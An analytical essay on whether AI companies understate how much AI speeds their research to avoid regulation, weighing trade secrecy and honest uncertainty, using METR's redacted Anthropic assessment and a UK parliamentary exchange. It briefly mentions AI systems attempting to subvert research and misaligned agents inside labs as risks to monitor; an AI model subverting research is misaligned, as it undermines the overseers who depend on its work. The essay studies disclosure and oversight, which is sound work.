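| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Public First, which favours tighter rules | $1 million |
| Anthropic | A nonprofit associated with Public First | Millions of dollars, on condition that none goes to elections |

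*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the super PACs opposing state rules as backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Sledge more precisely attributes the money behind the super PAC Leading the Future to OpenAI's president and investors. Brockman, the president, can spend his own money without speaking for OpenAI, but he helps run the company, and his preferences probably influence how it deals with regulators.

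Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts contributions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz at more than $180 million. This total includes money from both companies and individuals, and from both supporters and opponents of stricter rules, so it does not measure the size of a campaign against regulation.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million (42%) was spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act. Leading the Future worked to defeat him, and he lost in June (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). By September, OpenAI was listing the RAISE Act among the laws it had supported.

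The attack on Bores is the clearest sign that powerful people at OpenAI and among its investors feared political consequences. The law he sponsored had no disclosure rules specific to automated research, so donors willing to punish him for it would presumably worry more about a law that made companies reveal a large research speedup. But they may have opposed him because they disliked having different rules in every state, in which case they might accept a similar federal law.

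The campaign also had political drawbacks. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. In October, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to make the second gift, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Most of the Republicans the AI groups supported then lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

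### Why a company might ask for rules it would find costly

Suppose two rival companies each expect to earn $100 billion. If one slows down alone, it will earn $70 billion and its rival $130 billion. If a law makes both slow down, each will earn $95 billion. A company that worries about the danger might accept losing $5 billion under the law but refuse to lose $30 billion by slowing down alone.

Suppose the company's own safety framework requires it to slow down when its research speedup reaches a factor of 2. It could lobby sincerely for the law and still understate its speedup until the law passed, because crossing its own threshold first would cost it six times as much. Public support for rules that bind everyone is therefore weak evidence against selective understatement. Anthropic endorsed the employees' letter in July and omitted its uncertainty about a twofold acceleration from its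 public risk report in August.

A company that supports regulation early can also help write it. Lehane wants national rules for a handful of well-resourced laboratories, with common tests and independent assessment. Large companies sometimes favour rules whose paperwork only they can afford, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's critics accuse it of seeking this kind of advantage. Lehane's proposal doesn't fit that pattern well, because it exempts start-ups and small developers. OpenAI could still benefit if the official tests resembled those it already runs.

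Calling for regulation can also improve a company's reputation, even if Congress never passes a law. Employees may prefer to work there, and politicians may trust the company more after an accident. Amodei openly relies on a similar effect, which he calls a "race to the top," when he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. A better test of a company's support for regulation is therefore whether it still backs a bill after legislators add definitions and penalties.

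### Where the assumption holds

The assumption that AI companies fear regulation is best supported in OpenAI's case. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and its president later funded a campaign against state AI rules. Since September 2026, however, OpenAI has asked for mandatory tracking of the progress it would want to hide if it feared regulation, so its earlier conduct is a less reliable guide to what it would do now.

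Anthropic funds advocates of tighter rules and has invited evaluators to work alongside its staff, so it does not act as if it fears regulation in general. It may still plausibly fear requirements that would slow it but not its rivals, and that fear would be enough to give it a motive to selectively understate its research speedups.

The assumption that these companies fear regulation remains unproven for Google. Google objected to SB 1047, but a company can oppose a bill for many reasons, and a few senior employees' signatures do not show that Google has changed its position.

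## Telling understatement apart from trade secrecy and uncertainty

An AI company that fears regulation has a motive to publish a low speedup figure, or none, but a company might also do this to guard its research methods from rivals, or because it doesn't know how much AI is speeding up its work. A regulator would want to know which reason applies, because each needs a different response. If the company is hiding a speedup to avoid regulation, the regulator would have to require it to report. A company guarding secrets may only need a confidential way to report, and one that doesn't know its speedup needs better measurements.

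### What each explanation predicts

Suppose AI has sped up a company's progress by a factor of 2.2 and the company's safety framework has a threshold at 2. If the company fears regulation, it might publish "somewhat below 2" and still describe at length how its researchers use AI. If it fears its rivals, it might publish 2.2 and refuse to explain how it achieved the speedup. If it can't measure the speedup well, it might write "between 1.4 and 3", and its internal memos would be just as vague.

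| | Fear of regulation | Trade secrecy | Honest uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company withholds | The speedup, and evidence that it is high | Research methods and details of computing power, whether the speedup is high or low | Nothing in particular |
| From whom | Mainly legislators and regulators | Mainly rivals | Nobody |
| Errors in its published figures | Too low | In no particular direction | In both directions |
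| As the threshold nears | More caution | No change | No change |
| A year later | Still withholds evidence if the duty still applies | Releases more as its methods go out of date | Gives narrower ranges as its data improve |

These explanations can overlap. A company that can't tell whether its research speedup is 1.8x or 2.3x can report whichever figure suits it, and a company with real trade secrets can use them as an excuse for disclosing less than it could.

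A missing figure is especially hard to interpret because companies also have a marketing motive. If they publish strong results and leave out weak ones, as Chan and colleagues expect, a missing figure is probably unimpressive, whereas under the understatement hypothesis it would probably be alarmingly high. OpenAI has not published a speedup factor, which could support either conclusion, but the company may well never have calculated one.

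Uncertainty is a serious explanation because the methods for estimating research speedups are so new. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complained that companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. She was writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but estimates of research speed have much the same problem.

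Honest uncertainty should sometimes produce figures that are too high, and Anthropic may have published one. An earlier system card reported that heavy users of its model estimated their labour uplift at a median of 2 and a mean above 3. Hjalmar Wijk, an AI researcher quoted in the forum post *wunan's shortform*, suspected that these numbers were inflated. He also objected that Anthropic had given very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration. If Wijk was right about the survey, Anthropic had published an error that made its model look more useful for research than it was. A company trying to stay below a threshold for automated research would have had good reason to catch such an error.

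### What METR could and could not discuss

Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment are the main publicly known case of a company withholding evidence about its research speed. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it was "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

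Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted text, and Mowshowitz both described what was missing. Set against METR's conclusions, the gaps look like this:

| What METR could conclude in public | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before | A wide range of evidence beyond the benchmark index |
| AI had probably become the main cause | Reasons for crediting AI |
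| METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration | The analysis of individual bottlenecks |

Rivals would find much of this valuable. If Anthropic's analysis showed, for example, that a shortage of training data was no longer slowing it down, a competitor would learn that the problem had a solution and might guess what it was. Evidence that AI had caused the acceleration would probably include details of how researchers used it and how the company allocated its computing power. Three weeks before METR published, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed compute and training information as commercially sensitive, so the company did not invent the category to suit METR's findings.

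A regulator would want the same evidence, so the contents of the redactions can't reveal the motive. What Anthropic left in is more informative. In the private version of its August risk report, Anthropic conceded that a speedup above 2 was plausible. This admission was non-public and embarrassing, and it would not help anyone train a better model. Anthropic could have removed it under its agreement with METR. It would have been tempted to if it mainly feared regulators, but would have had no reason to if it mainly feared rivals.

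Anthropic had less freedom to choose than this suggests, because METR had kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. If Anthropic had redacted the concession, METR could have told readers that something important to its conclusion was missing, and they would probably have imagined something worse than the concession.

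The same rights limit how much a company can understate by redacting. METR controlled its conclusions, so if the hidden evidence had pointed to a threefold acceleration, it could have published an estimate of 3 and noted that Anthropic had removed the support for it. Its actual estimate of about 2 already takes the hidden evidence into account. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than it could make in public. That may be so, but the stronger case would still be for an estimate of about 2. The redactions make the estimate harder for readers to check, but they don't lower it.

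Still, Brinsa quotes METR's remark that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Both organisations were unsure how to read the redacted evidence, so it is unlikely that Anthropic was withholding decisive proof. Their uncertainty also makes the secrecy more harmful, because review by people with different views helps most when evidence is ambiguous.

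With redaction, readers can at least see that something has been withheld. METR's review of Anthropic's February report found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on unpublished tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, all of which Anthropic had only summarised. METR did not review whether leaving out the details was appropriate. A company can also cut a sentence from its own report without marking the omission, which is how the concession about a factor of 2 was left out of the public version in August.

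The volume of redactions also varies by subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from what the text noted, none of the four had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. Anthropic's much heavier redactions in November are consistent with trade secrecy, since a study of research speed has to cover a company's most valuable methods. They are also consistent with fear of regulation, since research speed is the subject with a threshold. The two explanations would be easier to tell apart if another company, with a different threshold or none, had undergone the same study.

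### How much the access counts

Anthropic was not obliged to give METR access. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic invited METR's researchers to review internal data and interview staff as the company prepared to sell shares. METR began in mid-August, a month before Amodei publicly committed the company to giving evaluators this kind of access. By October, when Anthropic announced that a METR team was getting access like an employee's, it had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The August invitation is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's attitude than the later access, which the company had already promised.

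The invitation put Anthropic's trade secrets at risk as well as its published figures, because any outsider who sees a company's training data could leak something or later work for a rival. Anthropic's stated policy is to show evaluators what it can't show the public and have them publish reasoned conclusions. This makes sense for a company that wants to keep secrets from competitors while remaining accountable to outsiders.

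Anthropic may have had less flattering reasons for granting the access. Investors might have welcomed independent confirmation that it was improving its models quickly. The company could also decline individual requests, and it may have expected a milder result, as METR's own team had. Even so, a company determined to keep its acceleration quiet had safer options, such as not commissioning a study at all, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to have chosen. The access is therefore stronger evidence against fear of regulation than the redactions are for it.

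### A worked example

A company's openness about how much of its code AI writes is weak evidence of whether it understates selectively. Suppose, for illustration, that a candid company would publish a high figure with probability 0.9, a company that understates selectively would do so with probability 0.8 (perhaps because it sometimes holds back for fear of a future law), and a company that plays down everything would do so with probability 0.1.

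To get ratios above 1 when the statement favours candour, divide the candid company's probability by each of the others:

candour against selective understatement = 0.9 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.1

candour against blanket understatement = 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9

If a reader initially thought the three hypotheses equally likely, the announcement would raise the probability of candour from 33% to 50% and lower that of blanket understatement to about 6%. The probability of selective understatement would also rise, to 44%, because the announcement is strong evidence against blanket understatement but only weak evidence against selective understatement.

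A company's repeated announcements of its code share are not independent evidence, because once it has decided that the figure is good publicity, it will nearly always publish the next one, whatever it does with its speedup figures. A reader who treated eight quarterly announcements as independent would raise 1.125 to the eighth power and wrongly conclude that they favoured candour over selective understatement by about 2.6 to 1.

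The result depends on the assumed 0.8 probability that a selective company would publish its code share. If that probability were 0.3, the ratio would be 3 and the announcement would be useful evidence of candour. Someone who thinks legislators pay close attention to code shares should choose a value closer to 0.3, though I have seen little sign that they do.

The same arithmetic applies to redactions. If a company guarding secrets would redact METR's evidence with probability 0.9, and a company afraid of regulation with probability 0.8, the redactions favour trade secrecy by only about 1.1 to 1. Better evidence has to come from situations where the two companies would behave differently.

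### Reporting in confidence

Confidential reporting creates such a situation, because it removes the risk from rivals but not from regulators. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share commercially sensitive measures only with a select group, such as outside auditors or key government decision makers. They recommend that governments develop systems for this and name four promising measures to start with: how much AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, how a company divides its computing power, and how much of its research spending goes to capital.

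None of these is a speedup factor, though the division of computing power would help an official estimate one. Chan and colleagues also think outsiders could start estimating that division, and the number of researchers, from public sources. If so, a company has a weaker case for keeping even a rough figure secret.

Governments could publish industry-wide totals or averages. Suppose three companies confidentially report progress speedups of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.3. If an agency published the average, 1.7, each company could work out the sum of its two rivals' figures but not either figure individually. The average would not show that one company had passed a factor of 2, so the agency would also need to publish the number of companies above that threshold.

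A company that refuses to join a well-protected scheme like this can't easily cite competition as its reason. It might still distrust the agency's security or worry that officials would pass the figures on.

### Comparing private and public versions

If outsiders have both versions of a report, they can set aside every omitted passage that would help a rival and look at the rest. If the company was only shortening the text, some of the remaining omissions should make its speedup look smaller and others should make it look larger. If nearly all of them make it look smaller, trade secrecy can't be the reason.

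Anthropic's August risk report is the only case with enough public detail to try to separate these explanations. Conceding that a speedup above 2 was plausible gave no method away, so secrecy does not explain why the company left the concession out of the public version. Uncertainty does not explain it either, since the company expressed that uncertainty in the private version. The remaining explanations are that the company wanted to keep the public figure below the threshold, or that an editor wanted a simpler sentence. I think the first is somewhat more likely because this sentence mattered most for the threshold, but one omission is not enough to show a pattern. Anyone with the full private version could count any others.

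### Comparing audiences

A company that fears regulation can be expected to give investors a higher figure than it gives legislators or safety reviewers. One protecting trade secrets would more likely give every audience the same figure and withhold its method. Comparing statements works only if they concern the same quantity at about the same time, and most of the available pairs fail one of these conditions. Anthropic's prospectus came almost three months after its August report, long enough for the true figure to have changed. Google DeepMind's October report and its chief's November interview were closer together but may have described different quantities.

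Pip White, who runs Anthropic's UK and Ireland office, has since answered questions from a British parliamentary committee on the company's behalf, in a letter of 4 December titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR that the company's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. That statement is at least as strong as telling investors that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold.

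So on this test Anthropic does not appear to have given legislators the softer account. But METR's findings had been public for a month, and White could hardly have disputed them without evidence. White also did not mention the threshold, although the two findings Anthropic accepted roughly match the two conditions for crossing it.

### Estimates and definitions near a threshold

If companies shade their figures to avoid a threshold, more estimates than expected will fall just below it. Suppose ten estimates published over several years are within 0.2 of a threshold of 2. If honest estimates were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of nine or more falling below would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. Neither secrecy nor uncertainty would produce such a lopsided result.

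Far fewer than ten estimates exist so far. Anthropic's August statement is one, and OpenAI doesn't publish a speedup factor. OpenAI rated its models below High for self-improvement in September and High in November, as an honest company would if its models were getting better.

A rising figure also has to pass through the range just below the threshold, so how long it stays there is more informative than whether it was there. If a company's speedup grows by 0.1 a month, it should take two months to get from 1.8 to 2, so eight months of reports that it was "just below 2" would be suspicious. Anthropic's change from "not yet" in August to "may imminently meet" in November is not suspicious. But the second phrase would be much harder to defend if Anthropic were still using it in the summer of 2027 and its models had kept improving as fast as they are now.

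Another warning sign of understatement is a company changing its definitions, particularly as it approaches its threshold. Trade secrecy gives it no reason to do this, but uncertainty can if the old measure has stopped working. Anthropic revised its threshold and OpenAI replaced its research tests in July 2026, though neither change is strong evidence of understatement.

Companies could make this much easier to judge by giving results under both the old and new definitions in at least one more report. Everyone could then see whether a model would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

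### Parliament's request and the case for a subpoena

The British committee is now testing whether Anthropic's secrecy is aimed only at rivals. In the same letter, White declined to give the committee the unredacted METR report or the missing information, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

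The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote back the same day. In his reply, also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), he pointed out that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne took Anthropic's concern about rivals at face value and did not accuse the company of understating anything, but he objected that the concern reinforced fears that companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

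If Anthropic agrees, that will be good evidence that it was mainly worried about competitors. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because politicians and their staff can leak and may not have the security that an AI company expects of an evaluator. But Anthropic could offer a compromise, such as letting members read the report in a secure room, or showing it to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body it already works with. If it refused every such arrangement, its explanation would seem less credible.

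The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz endorsed the idea when he wrote about METR's assessment, although he praised the company for allowing the investigation and was willing to accept the redactions in exchange for it. He thinks Congress should want to see the full report and learn everything else that Anthropic and Amodei know and really think.

The best argument for a subpoena is that whether a company is understating its speedup depends on what it believes, and the most direct evidence of that is in documents its staff wrote before anyone outside was looking. Drafts of the August report might show who removed the concession about a factor of 2, and whether the comment beside it was about the threshold or the length of the paragraph. Internal forecasts would show what speedup the company assumed in its plans. Congress could review this material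 in closed session, which would mostly answer the objection that disclosure would help rivals.

The main argument against a subpoena is that it would fall hardest on Anthropic, the company that has been most open, which wrote down its doubts and let METR read them. Other companies might decide it is safer not to invite evaluators or put awkward estimates in writing. Congress could reduce that problem by sending the same demand to OpenAI and Google, which have had less outside scrutiny of their research speed and so have more information that outsiders haven't seen.

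A subpoena also wouldn't produce a reliable speedup figure. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and staff and still thought the speedup could be 1.3x or 3x. Congress would learn what the company believed, and possibly that its researchers disagreed with one another.
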